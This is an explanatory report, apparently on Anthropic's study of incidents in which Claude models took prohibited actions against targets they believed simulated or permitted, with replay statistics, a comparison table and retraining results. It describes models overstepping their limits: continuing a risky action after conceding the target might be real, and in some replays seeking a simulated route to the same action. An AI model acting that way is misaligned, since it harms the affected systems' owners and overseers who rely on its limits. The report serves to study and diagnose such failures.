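Anthropic also replayed parts of the incidents with changes to see what would alter the models' behaviour. At one point in the Mythos 5 incident, with stronger signs that the system was real, the model said the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still took the risky action in about 45% of them. If the only problem had been a mistaken belief that the system was simulated, weakening that belief should have made the model more cautious. Telling the model outright that the system was real did stop that action, although in 22% of replays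 the model then looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

The three models that Anthropic examined closely responded to different information.

| Model | What it said about the target | What had little effect | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Simulated | Stronger signs that the system was real | An unambiguous statement that it was real |
| Internal research model | Simulated, until it recognised a real company | The company's name, which led it to back off in only 5.5% of replays | A statement in its own reasoning that the target was real |
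| Claude Opus 4.7 | Real, but part of the exercise | More evidence that the company was real | A note that access was prohibited |

Opus 4.7 comes closest to a simple error of judgement, because it wrongly believed it had permission and stopped when told it didn't. It almost never questioned that belief on its own, but when investigators asked who had given permission, it conceded every time that its actions were not permitted, so it could evidently see the problem once someone raised it. The research model's conduct also depended heavily on what it believed. When Anthropic gave it a way to abandon the task without penalty, it did so in every replay from the point where it lost its original target. Mythos 5 provides the strongest evidence of recklessness, since it often continued after acknowledging that the target might be real.

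Reminders had a similar effect to the prompts in Everitt and colleagues' experiments. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when a reminder of the permitted targets was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when three more steps of its own work followed the reminder. The model could apply the rule, but its own recent activity weakened the rule's influence. The failure is therefore hard to classify as either a missing skill or a wrong goal.

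Retraining can also help distinguish a lost skill from an unused one. Anthropic took a version of Mythos 5 from partway through training and trained it further on situations designed to teach appropriate limits, including impossible tasks where only accepting failure was rewarded. Its average score for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 to 10, fell from 5.2 to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. If practice in accepting failure makes a model read evidence more fairly, the drive to finish the task was probably distorting its reading. But the training covered a range of situations, and some of them may have improved its judgement directly.

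There is also a more innocent explanation for the bias. Anthropic points out that many of its training environments are simulations, so its models may tend to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. To separate this habit from a drive to finish, one could show the model the same mixed evidence in a harmless task that it may continue only if its surroundings are real. If the model now concludes that they are real, it is fitting its conclusions to the task, but if it still concludes that they are simulated and stops, it has trouble judging its situation.
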